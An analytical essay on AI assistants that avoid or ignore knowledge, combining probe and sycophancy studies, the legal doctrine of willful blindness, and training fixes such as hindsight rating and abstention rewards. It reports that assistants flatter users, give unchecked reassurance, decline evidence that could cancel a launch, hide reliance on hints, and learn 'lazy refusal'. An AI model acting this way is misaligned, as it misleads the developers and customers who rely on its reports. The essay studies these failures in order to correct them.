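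Reasoning of this kind raises the question of when the model commits to an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and excluded cases where its written reasoning mentioned the hint. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize the motivated cases.

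The probes could predict to some extent whether the model's reasoning would be motivated before it had written any. Given one case that would turn out to be motivated and one that would not, they ranked the two correctly 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes applied to the model's activity after it had finished reasoning identified motivated cases better than GPT-5-nano, a language model that was given the entire written reasoning.

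Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify the hinted answer at different points in one model's reasoning. The probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell to about the level of guessing (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though it never mentions the hint in writing.

But "motivated" is a strong word for these cases. A model that switches its answer on an expert's advice may be updating sensibly, and its only fault may be that its explanation leaves out the advice. The experiment also used explicit hints and multiple-choice questions, and the researchers don't know whether the activity their probes detect helps cause the switch.

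In *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), probes that read a model's activity before it began to reason predicted sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the reasoning. A model may therefore lean towards the user's answer from the start, but some of its commitment to that answer seems to develop as it reasons.

The models in Duszenko's study also differed in where the signs of sycophancy appeared. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, probes predicted sycophancy much better than the text of the reasoning did. In Falcon-H1R, the text predicted it better. A probe that detects unused knowledge in one model may therefore miss it in another.

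### Absent, unused or contradicted

The best explanation for most of this evidence is that models still have the knowledge but don't use it, and the worst is that training erased it. In small models, a user's opinion takes effect before the correct answer has formed, so the model often has no finished answer to contradict. But the bad fact still restrained the assistant in Marketplace, so it may be more accurate to say that other influences outweigh what a model knows than that the model doesn't use it.

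Contradiction is a better description than ignorance when the model has already answered correctly and the user challenges it. It may also fit some of the false claims in Marketplace, where the list plainly showed that the product lacked the feature. Howe and Carroll's model falls between ignorance and contradiction, since it considered the principles but did not let them change its choice.

A model's neglect of what it knows is strategic only if it happens because using that knowledge had lowered approval. The sycophancy experiments cannot distinguish this from a general tendency to believe what users write. Researchers could distinguish them by giving an assistant a broken release that its developer is sure is fine, and a sound release that its developer is sure is broken. A model that gives too much weight to users' claims would agree equally readily in both cases, while one that neglects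 unwelcome facts in particular would agree more readily that the broken release is fine.

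## When is ignorance blameworthy, and who would be to blame here?

Suppose that the assistant says the release looks fine, the developer ships it, and customers' payments fail. Nobody lied about the payment test, because nobody had run it. Who deserves blame depends partly on when "I didn't know" is a good excuse. (Here "the developer" is the person who asked about the release, and "the company" is the firm that trained the assistant.)

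Criminal law often accepts ignorance of the facts as an excuse. In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch (2019) gives the example of someone who punches what he thinks is a pillow and realizes too late that it is a person. He might escape conviction for assault. But if ignorance always excused people, they could break the law safely by taking care not to learn what they were doing. The doctrine of willful blindness prevents this by treating deliberate avoidance of a probable fact much like knowledge of it.

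### The driver who didn't look

Charles Jewell drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He testified that a stranger had paid him $100 to drive the car and that he didn't know it contained drugs (Husak and Callender, 1994, *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*). Other evidence suggested that he knew about the compartment and had reason to think it held marijuana, but had avoided making sure so that he could deny responsibility.

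In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a drug conviction under a law that required Jewell to have acted "knowingly". The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict him even if he didn't know about the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The appeals court's majority argued that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they aren't completely certain of. The majority also worried that drug traffickers would exploit any other rule, since many couriers could truthfully testify that they had never looked.

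Anthony Kennedy and three other judges dissented because the instruction left out two safeguards. It didn't require the jury to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package while they are on holiday in Mexico. The child may decide to take it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he has strong reason to suspect drugs. The instruction also didn't tell the jury to acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs.

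Kennedy took both safeguards from the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes. Under section 2.02(7), people count as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. The Delaware Code's *§ 255. Knowledge of high probability* (2025) repeats this rule almost word for word. Missouri's legislature adopted the template's basic definition of "knowingly" but left this rule out. According to Lexplug's case summary, *State v. Nations*, a Missouri court therefore held that awareness of a high probability proved only recklessness.

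Charlow (1992) complained in *Wilful Ignorance and Criminal Culpability* that courts had developed the doctrine mostly without explaining why statutes that require knowledge should cover people who lack it.

### The two-part test

The US Supreme Court set out the modern test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a fryer made by SEB, a French company, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing Pentalpha's fryer.

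Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the American sales it encouraged infringed a patent. The Supreme Court held that willful blindness could meet this requirement if a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately acted to avoid learning it. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court found this too weak, because a known risk may not be a high probability and an indifferent person may do nothing to avoid the truth. But it upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. The majority could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

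This places willful blindness between knowledge and recklessness. The table applies these legal terms to a person who approves the release.

| State of mind | What the person thinks or does about the payment defect |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Is aware of the defect |
| Willful blindness | Thinks a defect is highly probable and deliberately avoids finding out |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a defect |
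| Negligence | Is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it |

Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented again. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, because someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine would be unnecessary, because evidence that someone avoided learning a fact often helps to prove that they actually knew it.

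The Ninth Circuit, which decided Jewell's case, now recommends the jury instruction *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, which contains both safeguards Kennedy wanted. It also rules out convicting defendants who were merely negligent, careless or foolish. Prosecutors there don't have to prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defence, although Sarch notes that some other federal courts do require this.

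### Is avoiding the truth as bad as knowing it?

The usual justification for the doctrine is the equal culpability thesis, which holds that people who act in willful ignorance are as culpable as those who act knowingly. Sarch illustrates it with the head of a car company who correctly suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again.

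Sarch bases culpability on how little regard an action shows for other people's legally protected interests. He argues that willfully ignorant people are always at least reckless, because they go ahead despite their suspicions. As Webster summarizes his view in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, people also have a duty to inform themselves reasonably. Other things being equal, the willfully ignorant are as culpable as people who know if they breach that duty seriously enough.

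The thesis is more convincing for some willfully ignorant people than for others. A courier who would deliver the drugs even if he saw them, and who avoids looking only so that he can deny knowing, seems about as bad as one who looks and delivers them anyway. Another courier would refuse to drive if she found drugs. Her ignorance is still blameworthy, but she shows more regard for others. The pooled dictator-game results suggest, very roughly, that nearly half of those who stayed ignorant were like her. Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) argues that the broad version of the thesis, which many courts accept, covers too many people.

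The reason for staying ignorant may also matter. Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that some doctors and lawyers justifiably avoid learning whether a patient or client is telling the truth. On her view, ignorance is blameworthy only when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified. A coding assistant that declined to search customers' private card records for the cause of a payment fault could have a similar justification.

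Husak and Callender object on different grounds. They argue that if a statute requires knowledge, convicting a defendant who lacks it conflicts with the principle that the state may punish only what the law forbids, even if he is as culpable as someone who knew. A legislature could change the definition of knowledge, as the Model Penal Code does, but they also find fault with the Code's definition.

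In their example, a stranger offers two tourists $100 each to deliver two suitcases and says that one is empty, but not which. If each tourist takes one suitcase, neither has reason to put the chance of carrying something illegal above one half. Yet both could be willfully ignorant if they deliberately avoid looking inside. Sarch agrees that a suspicion of 30% or 40% can be enough for willful ignorance. He adds that the Model Penal Code's rule is also too broad, because it covers someone who thinks there is a 60% chance they are carrying drugs but has no feasible way to check and has not avoided finding out.

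### Ignorance as a moral fault

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas distinguished in the *Summa Theologiae* between ignorance that people cannot help and ignorance that is voluntary. Ignorance is directly voluntary when people choose not to know so that they have an excuse, or so that nothing holds them back from sinning. It is indirectly voluntary when they neglect to learn what they could and should know. Aquinas thought that indirectly voluntary ignorance could make a sin less serious, but that directly voluntary ignorance made it worse because it showed how determined the person was to sin. On that view, the equal culpability thesis sometimes assigns too little blame.

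W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects it needs expensive repairs, but he talks himself out of this by recalling its many safe voyages and trusting in Providence. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. He collects the insurance when it sinks in mid-ocean.

Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was sound on the evidence he had. The Model Penal Code's rule on high probability would not cover him, since he actually believed it was, though a charge based on recklessness or negligence might. Clifford also says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. By the same reasoning, a person who approved an untested release would still be to blame even if the payment code happened to work.

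Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates two acts that are both present in these cases, the one that leaves a person ignorant and the one the person later does out of ignorance. In her example, quoted in Licon's *You Oughta Know* (2025), a doctor much like Lynch's blinds a patient with too much oxygen because he hasn't read his medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a "benighting" act because it left him ignorant when he later chose the treatment.

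The doctor is clearly to blame for not reading the journal. Whether he is also to blame for the treatment is less clear, because he believed it was right. A colleague might also have neglected the journal but had no patients who needed oxygen. If only the benighting act (not reading the journal) counts, the two are equally blameworthy. If the treatment adds to the blame, the first doctor deserves more because he happened to have patients who needed oxygen.

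In the release example, skipping the payment test is the benighting act, and telling the developer that the release looks fine is the later act done in ignorance.

### How far back does blame go?

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that tracing blame to earlier acts leads to a sceptical conclusion. People who act wrongly out of ignorance are to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier act for which they are to blame. But the earlier act may also have involved ignorance. Perhaps the doctor thought that seeing patients was a better use of his time than reading journals, and didn't realize he was doing anything wrong. We would then have to look for blame in a still earlier act.

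The search for the source of blame can stop only at something the person did while knowing it was wrong. Zimmerman thinks that such acts are much rarer than people assume, and that many people who seem culpable are therefore not to blame. Rosen emphasizes how hard it is to tell whether such an act occurred, which would leave us with little confidence in our judgements of blame.

William FitzPatrick (2008) replies that blame doesn't need to start with someone knowingly doing wrong. People can be to blame for their ignorance if we could reasonably have expected them to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed to because of vices such as laziness, arrogance or dogmatism. The doctor could have read the journal, and thinking that he didn't need to may be a sign of arrogance. A sceptic will ask whether it is fair to expect people to correct a vice they don't recognize.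 Sarch's theory offers another way to stop the regress, because an act can show too little regard for others even if the person doesn't think it is wrong.

The regress applies to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. Ignorance of right and wrong usually matters less in criminal law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, for example, prosecutors generally don't have to prove that defendants knew their conduct was a crime. Husak's *Ignorance of Wrongdoing and Mens Rea* (2022) explores the more forgiving idea that some people who don't know their conduct is wrong lack the guilty state of mind an offence requires.

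Licon asks what people ought to find out now rather than what they should have found out earlier. His example is Winston, who enjoys meat but suspects that eating it is wrong. Winston avoids talking to vegetarians and throws away their leaflets because he thinks their arguments would persuade him to stop. Licon argues that Winston has a moral duty to get the knowledge he is avoiding, because he can get it and is aware that it would be enough to make him act rightly. A weightier duty can override this one, for instance if knowing would cause more suffering than it prevented.

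Like Lynch, Licon thinks that a suspicion is enough to guide someone in avoiding knowledge, but that a vague suspicion doesn't make them culpable. The duty therefore depends on where suspicion ends and justified belief begins.

Oddly, it also implies that someone who would keep eating meat whatever he learned has no duty of this kind to learn more, although he may still have a duty to stop. Licon's duty applies to people who would act differently if they knew more, and they also have a motive to avoid finding out. The same is true of AI models that report whatever they find.

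### Could the assistant be willfully blind?

No court could convict an AI assistant under the *Model Penal Code*, which defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. It is still useful to ask whether an assistant's behaviour could match the elements of willful blindness.

The release example started with a 30% chance of a payment defect. That may be a substantial risk, but it probably isn't a "high probability", so a person who ignored it would look more reckless than willfully blind. If the changes looked risky enough to raise the chance to 60%, "willfully blind" would fit better. Researchers could test whether an assistant registers the difference by measuring how strongly it internally believes the code is faulty in each case.

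Approval training could also reduce testing without any such belief. In the earlier calculation, testing became less common even when the assistant couldn't tell which releases were risky. Such an assistant resembles a host in one of Sarch's examples. The host's dislike of a guest subconsciously stops him from thinking about the guest's seafood allergy, and he serves a salad dressing without checking the ingredients. Sarch calls this negligence, because the host isn't aware of the risk, but he argues that some motivated negligence deserves the same treatment as recklessness.

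The second part of the test, a deliberate step to avoid the truth, is also hard to establish. An assistant that never runs the payment test looks more indifferent than Pentalpha, which hid a relevant fact from its own lawyer. The assistant would resemble Pentalpha more closely if it noticed that a thorough test might fail and chose an easier one so that it could report a pass. The nearest published case is Tafveez's experiment, in which o3 often declined free evidence when finding a problem could have cancelled the launch. A person who did that, knowing that a problem was highly likely, might well meet both parts of the test.

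Wanting to save effort does not reliably excuse ignorance in law. The head of the car company gave a practical reason for refusing to investigate, but Sarch still counts him as willfully ignorant. The Ninth Circuit doesn't require proof that a defendant wanted an excuse. Motives can still matter there, because a judge may tell jurors that someone who failed to investigate out of concern for her safety did not deliberately avoid the truth.

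If the assistant actually believed the code was sound, it would fall under the same exception as the shipowner. A developer's confidence could cause this by changing what the assistant believed. An assistant might therefore not be willfully blind, either because it suspected nothing or because it had come to believe what the developer hoped was true.

### From the assistant to the company

Tracing accounts assume that the person who acts in ignorance also committed the earlier fault. The same doctor skipped the journal and later gave the oxygen. The assistant fits this pattern within a single session, since it skips the payment test and then reassures the developer. But the hypothesis is that it skips the test because approval training made skipping more likely, and the assistant didn't choose its training. The company chose to reward answers by how much raters liked them, and decided what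 the raters could see.

A comparable case is a hospital that pays doctors bonuses based on how satisfied patients are as they leave. If the doctors stop ordering unpleasant tests, the hospital is partly to blame. The doctors are also to blame, because they can see how the bonuses affect their work and resist that influence.

The assistant could still be to blame even though training shaped it, because we hold adults responsible even though they didn't choose their upbringing. FitzPatrick's reply suggests asking whether we could reasonably have expected the agent to do better. The assistant may be able to run the test when asked, but it is much less clear that it could recognize a trained habit of skipping tests and correct it on its own, as we expect a doctor to do. If it couldn't, any blame would lie with the company for its choice of reward.

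The company may have been ignorant too. If nobody there considered that approval training might discourage testing, the company was at most negligent, and only if someone should have considered it. If its staff recognized a substantial risk and went ahead without a good reason, they were reckless. It would currently be hard to show that a company believed the effect highly probable, because no published experiment has tested it directly. But companies know that their models sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done, which is a good reason to investigate.

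### When a company declines to test

A company could investigate by giving the release task to versions of its model saved before and after approval training. Whether refusing to do so would be willful blindness depends on what the company suspected and how easily it could have found out. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure how easily a company can establish a fact. For each procedure available to it, such as a database search or a statistical test, he calculates

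$$s = \frac{1}{1+T/\tau^*}\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $T$ is the expected time or other cost of the procedure, $\tau^*$ is a reference value that depends on the context, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the procedure gives a wrong result. The highest score among all the procedures measures how well placed the company is to know the fact.

For example, let $\tau^*$ be 30 days. Suppose that comparing saved versions of the model takes two days and gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. It scores about 0.84. Training a second copy without approval and comparing the two might take 60 days and be wrong only 5% of the time, for a score of 0.32. The company's score is therefore 0.84, so it would have difficulty arguing that the answer was out of reach. (These numbers are invented, and Perrier doesn't specify the thresholds that a court should use.)

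Perrier connects the scores to existing legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it has run a reliable enough procedure. It has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing, if it could reasonably have run one but didn't. It is willfully blind if it was aware of a high probability that something was true and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable test for it. A company that relies on a procedure it knows to be unreliable is reckless, and one that never builds the systems it needs to stay informed is negligent.

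In one of Perrier's examples, a data scientist at a drug company notices signs of a serious side effect and suggests a simple test on the full trial data. Her manager, worried about the drug's approval, tells her to keep to the original plan. The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose an engineer notices that a new assistant runs the payment test less often when developers say they hope to ship, and she proposes the two-day comparison. If her manager thinks she is probably right but tells her to wait until after the launch so that nobody has to deal with the result, the manager would be willfully blind or close to it.

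The company's score would still be 0.84 if nobody there had noticed anything, because it measures how easily a company could find something out, not how strongly anyone suspected it. A court would need other evidence, such as emails or meeting minutes, to show suspicion. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, for example, describes a missing evaluation for sycophancy, not a decision to avoid finding out.

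Perrier's explanation of willful blindness is also slightly inconsistent. He suggests that a score near 1 can come from a test that is quick, reliable or both, but his formula requires both, so an instant test that is wrong half the time scores only 0.5. He demonstrates the method on two imaginary firms with 62 invented documents, so it is unclear how useful it would be in a real case.

Measuring knowledge this way could also give companies a reason not to build tests. A company without saved versions of its model, or without staff to compare them, would score lower and might face a charge of negligence instead of willful blindness. The assistant has a similar incentive when trainers punish only the failures it knowingly hides. Perrier's negligence category reduces the problem, because a lasting inability to answer important questions still counts against the company, but only as a less serious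 fault.

Managers can also keep other people ignorant. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep colleagues from learning incriminating facts, courts can attribute the missing knowledge to the corporation. This would cover a manager who stopped the engineer's concerns from reaching the safety team. Applying the idea to a company that trains an assistant to overlook problems would need a further argument, since the assistant isn't an employee.

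### Raters and users

Individual raters probably deserve little blame. A contractor who reads only the assistant's closing message can't tell that it skipped the payment test and usually can't run the test. That contractor would be excused under both Licon's requirement that a person be able to get the knowledge and FitzPatrick's standard of what we can reasonably expect. Raters would be more responsible if they could see the command log and ignored instructions to check it. Even then, the company decides what to show them, how long they have and how their scores affect training.

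Users who click a thumbs-up button are even further removed from the result. Each click barely changes the reward, and a user has no reason to think that it might teach the assistant to avoid bad news. Together, the clicks may teach it that, but only the company can see them all and decide how much weight to give them.

The developer who ships the release has a larger share of the blame. She could have taken a few seconds to ask the assistant whether it had run the payment test. If she simply trusted the assistant, she may have been careless, depending on how much harm a failure could do and how reliable the assistant had been before. If the assistant told her it hadn't tested the payment code and she shipped anyway without a good reason, she was probably reckless.

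She could also use the assistant's ignorance to protect her own. Suppose she thinks the payment code is probably broken, tells the assistant to leave it out of the review, and then relies on the favourable answer. She would then be in much the same position as Pentalpha in *Global-Tech*, which got a favourable letter from its lawyer by withholding the fact he most needed. She would be the one deliberately avoiding the truth, since the assistant would have followed her instructions.

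Blaming the developer doesn't necessarily make the company less blameworthy. The company may be at fault for training an assistant to give unfounded reassurance, while she is at fault for relying on it despite her suspicions.

### Does the vocabulary fit?

Some people would say that an AI model can't be culpably ignorant. Bergstrom and Ogbunu's view that AI has no meaningful beliefs would rule out willful blindness, because the doctrine requires a person to believe that something is probable. Even if a model has beliefs in some functional sense, under Sarch's theory skipping a test shows too little regard for customers only if the model can have regard for them. Trainers can change a model's behaviour by changing the reward, without deciding whether it deserves blame.

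Corporations are a partial counterexample, since the law attributes knowledge to them even though they have no minds of their own. But courts have traditionally relied on what employees or directors knew, and punishing the firm gives those people a reason to behave differently. Sarch accepts that treating ignorant defendants as if they knew is a legal fiction, and argues that courts should use such fictions only with a good justification and clear limits. Extending the fiction to a model would need its own justification.

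Husak and Callender point out that "wilful ignorance" is largely a term of art that courts created so that they could convict people like Jewell. They recommend choosing the definition that serves this purpose with the fewest difficulties. Convicting an AI model would serve no comparable purpose, because a model doesn't stay ignorant in the hope of being acquitted. A company might, so the doctrine is useful when managers refuse to test their suspicions about their own product.

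## Which changes to training would make finding out pay?

If training penalizes only known falsehoods, an assistant can avoid the penalty by not checking whether its claims are true. In law, the doctrine of willful blindness closes this gap.

A penalty for contradicting a product's feature list could also miss many false assurances, because it would never apply to claims about features the list doesn't specify. In the Marketplace experiment by Liang and colleagues, the trained shopping assistant claimed that a product had a feature even more often when the list didn't specify it than when the list showed it was absent. Trainers would also have to penalize claims the assistant has no evidence for, or change the reward in some other way so that checking earns more reward than not checking.

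### Rating answers after the outcome

When raters give their scores before problems surface, an assistant gains by not looking for those problems. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *RLHS*, the earlier paper that the Marketplace shop comes from. They argue that a rater who scores advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice can make this prediction too optimistic. Their remedy, hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before the rater gives a score. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and then the customer rates the chatbot.

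The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B this way, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating both the customer and the world. They scored the usefulness of the advice from −1 to 1. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

With immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 (also on a scale from −1 to 1) but a usefulness of −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but usefulness rose to 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, usefulness was still 0.12.

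Two hundred people then tried versions of Llama-3-8B trained with each kind of feedback.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell which chatbot was better until they knew what they had bought. This is good evidence that delaying the rating can make a model more truthful about facts it has. But both chatbots could see the product list, so the experiment doesn't show whether delaying the rating would make a model look for facts it lacks.

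That depends on what the simulator knows. The experimenters had set each product's features, so they could check whether a purchase was suitable. Nobody knows in advance whether a release has a payment defect. Suppose the simulator invents a defect in 30% of releases and takes no account of the assistant's test. An assistant that runs the test and truthfully reports a pass would then lose its score 30% of the time anyway. On average it would earn

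$$0.7 \times (0.7 \times 0.9) + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.59$$

An assistant that never looked would earn $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, so training with this kind of hindsight would still favour ignorance. Liang and colleagues keep the simulation independent of what the chatbot says so that the chatbot has no reason to distort it. To apply this to inspection, the simulator would also need the real test result, taken from the command log rather than the assistant's message.

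Trainers could avoid simulation by running the payment test themselves after each answer and showing the rater the result. The rater would then see every defect the test catches before giving a rating, and looking would score 0.15 higher than not looking. This wouldn't help with problems the trainers have no test for.

Waiting for real outcomes would catch more of those, but the wait may have to be long. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rater can miss by stopping after $N$ steps. If each step's reward lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, and each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the error in comparing two policies is at most

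$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short delay therefore guarantees little, but it may help in practice if most failures happen early.

Hindsight can also be one-sided, so that raters catch false reassurance but not false alarms. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Similarly, a developer who holds back a sound release may never learn that it would have worked.

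### Correcting the reward

Trainers can leave the raters alone and adjust the reward afterwards. Shapira and colleagues derive such a correction for sycophancy. They ask which policy stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce without agreeing with users' false beliefs more often than the starting model did. The answer is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief:

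$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ for responses with and without the behaviour. If training without the penalty would increase agreement, the penalty keeps agreement exactly at its starting rate. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. This guarantee assumes ideal training, and the penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had.

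Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from each response's score reduced sycophancy when a system chose the highest-scoring of several responses. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their views and a system can endorse them through what it emphasises. A strongly optimised policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

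The same formula gives a penalty for skipping the payment test. In the release example with $\beta = 5$, $m_1$ is about 90 for skipping and $m_0$ is about 49 for testing, so the penalty is 0.12. This equals skipping's advantage, and deducting it would keep the inspection rate at 50%. Raising the rate to 90% would take a deduction of about 0.56.

A skipped test is easier to detect than an implied agreement because a log shows which tests the system ran. To set the penalty for skipping a test, trainers would need many runs of the same tasks, some with the test and some without, all scored by the reward model they intend to use. They would also have to decide which tests a careful developer would have wanted, since penalizing every skipped test would waste a lot of time.

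Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all tasks because a separate one for each prompt would be expensive and might not generalize, but a single penalty creates a further problem. Suppose again that a recognizable pattern appears in every defective release and in no others. The table shows how often the assistant would run the test after training.

| | Releases with a defect | Releases without a defect | All releases |
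|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After training, no penalty | 12% | 50% | 39% |
| After training, single penalty of 0.12 | 20% | 65% | 51% |

The penalty restores the average inspection rate, but mostly by adding tests that pass. Defective releases would need a deduction of 0.4 to keep their inspection rate at 50%. Trainers should therefore measure the reward gap separately for tasks where bad news is likely.

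### Credit for saying "I have not checked"

An assistant that hasn't run the test could say so, but many scoring systems give it no reason to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else always favours guessing over "I don't know". They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give less credit for admitting uncertainty than for a fairly good answer that contains invented facts.

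They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence target $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should expect to lose a point by answering.

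This kind of scoring also makes inspection more valuable. Before running the payment test, the assistant is 70% sure the release is fine. If a grader who knows the truth scores its answer, running the test guarantees 1 point whether the test passes or fails. Guessing earns 0.7 on average under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, so the test is worth 0.3. With a 90% target, guessing would lose 2 points on average, so without the test the assistant should say it doesn't know and earn 0. The test is then worth 1 point.

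Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search, right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Their argument is mainly about how developers score benchmarks, and they didn't train a model with the scoring they propose.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did train models with a similar reward in *TruthRL*. A correct answer earned 1, an admission of uncertainty earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions, with and without relevant documents in the prompt.

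| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

With right-or-wrong rewards, the model almost stopped expressing uncertainty. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but the model also gave fewer correct ones. Other researchers report a similar trade-off. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward that checked answers against retrieved documents. It then declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer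 In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate credit for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

Too much credit for refusing to answer can teach a model not to search for the answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With no reward for refusing, it answered 49.3% of questions correctly. When a refusal earned 0.05 points, compared with 1 for a correct answer, the model refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal", since refusing takes much less work than a series of searches.

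Such a small reward can do this much damage because the training scores each attempt at a question relative to the others. The algorithm subtracts the attempts' average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are refusals that earn 0.05 and four are wrong answers that earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.025, so each refusal gets an adjusted score of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. The scores would be the same if refusing earned a full point. *KARL* (2026) identifies this problem in training with fixed three-way rewards, where early refusals led to a collapse that the model couldn't recover from.

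Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse with rewards of the same form, so the outcome evidently depends on other details too, including how capable the model is at the start. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Even when refusing earned 0.2 points, this version refused only 23.9% of questions. If a model already finds answers fairly often, its attempts more often include a correct one, and refusing scores worse by comparison.

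Zhang and colleagues got better results by reducing the reward for refusing questions that the model could usually answer. They estimated the model's chance $p$ of answering each question correctly and set the basic reward for refusing at $1 - p^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing earned about 0.13 if the model was right half the time, and 0.45 if it was right only 5% of the time. They also lowered the reward when the model refused too often overall. For the version first trained to imitate searches, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

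A similar rule could suit the release example. The admission "I have not checked the payment code" would score low if the assistant could have run the test, and higher if it lacked permission. With the original scores, running the test earns 0.78, so the admission has to score less than 0.78 or the assistant will admit to not checking instead of running the test. The admission also has to score more than 0.9, which unchecked reassurance earns when defects never surface before the rating. No score can satisfy both conditions, so credit for candour can't make checking the highest-scoring choice unless trainers also lower the score for unchecked reassurance.

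### Paying for the check

Trainers could instead reward the inspection itself, using the log to confirm that it happened. *STaR-GATE* showed that a model can learn to ask better questions when the reward depends on the information those questions elicit. But rewarding inspection alone may teach the model to inspect without trying to learn anything.

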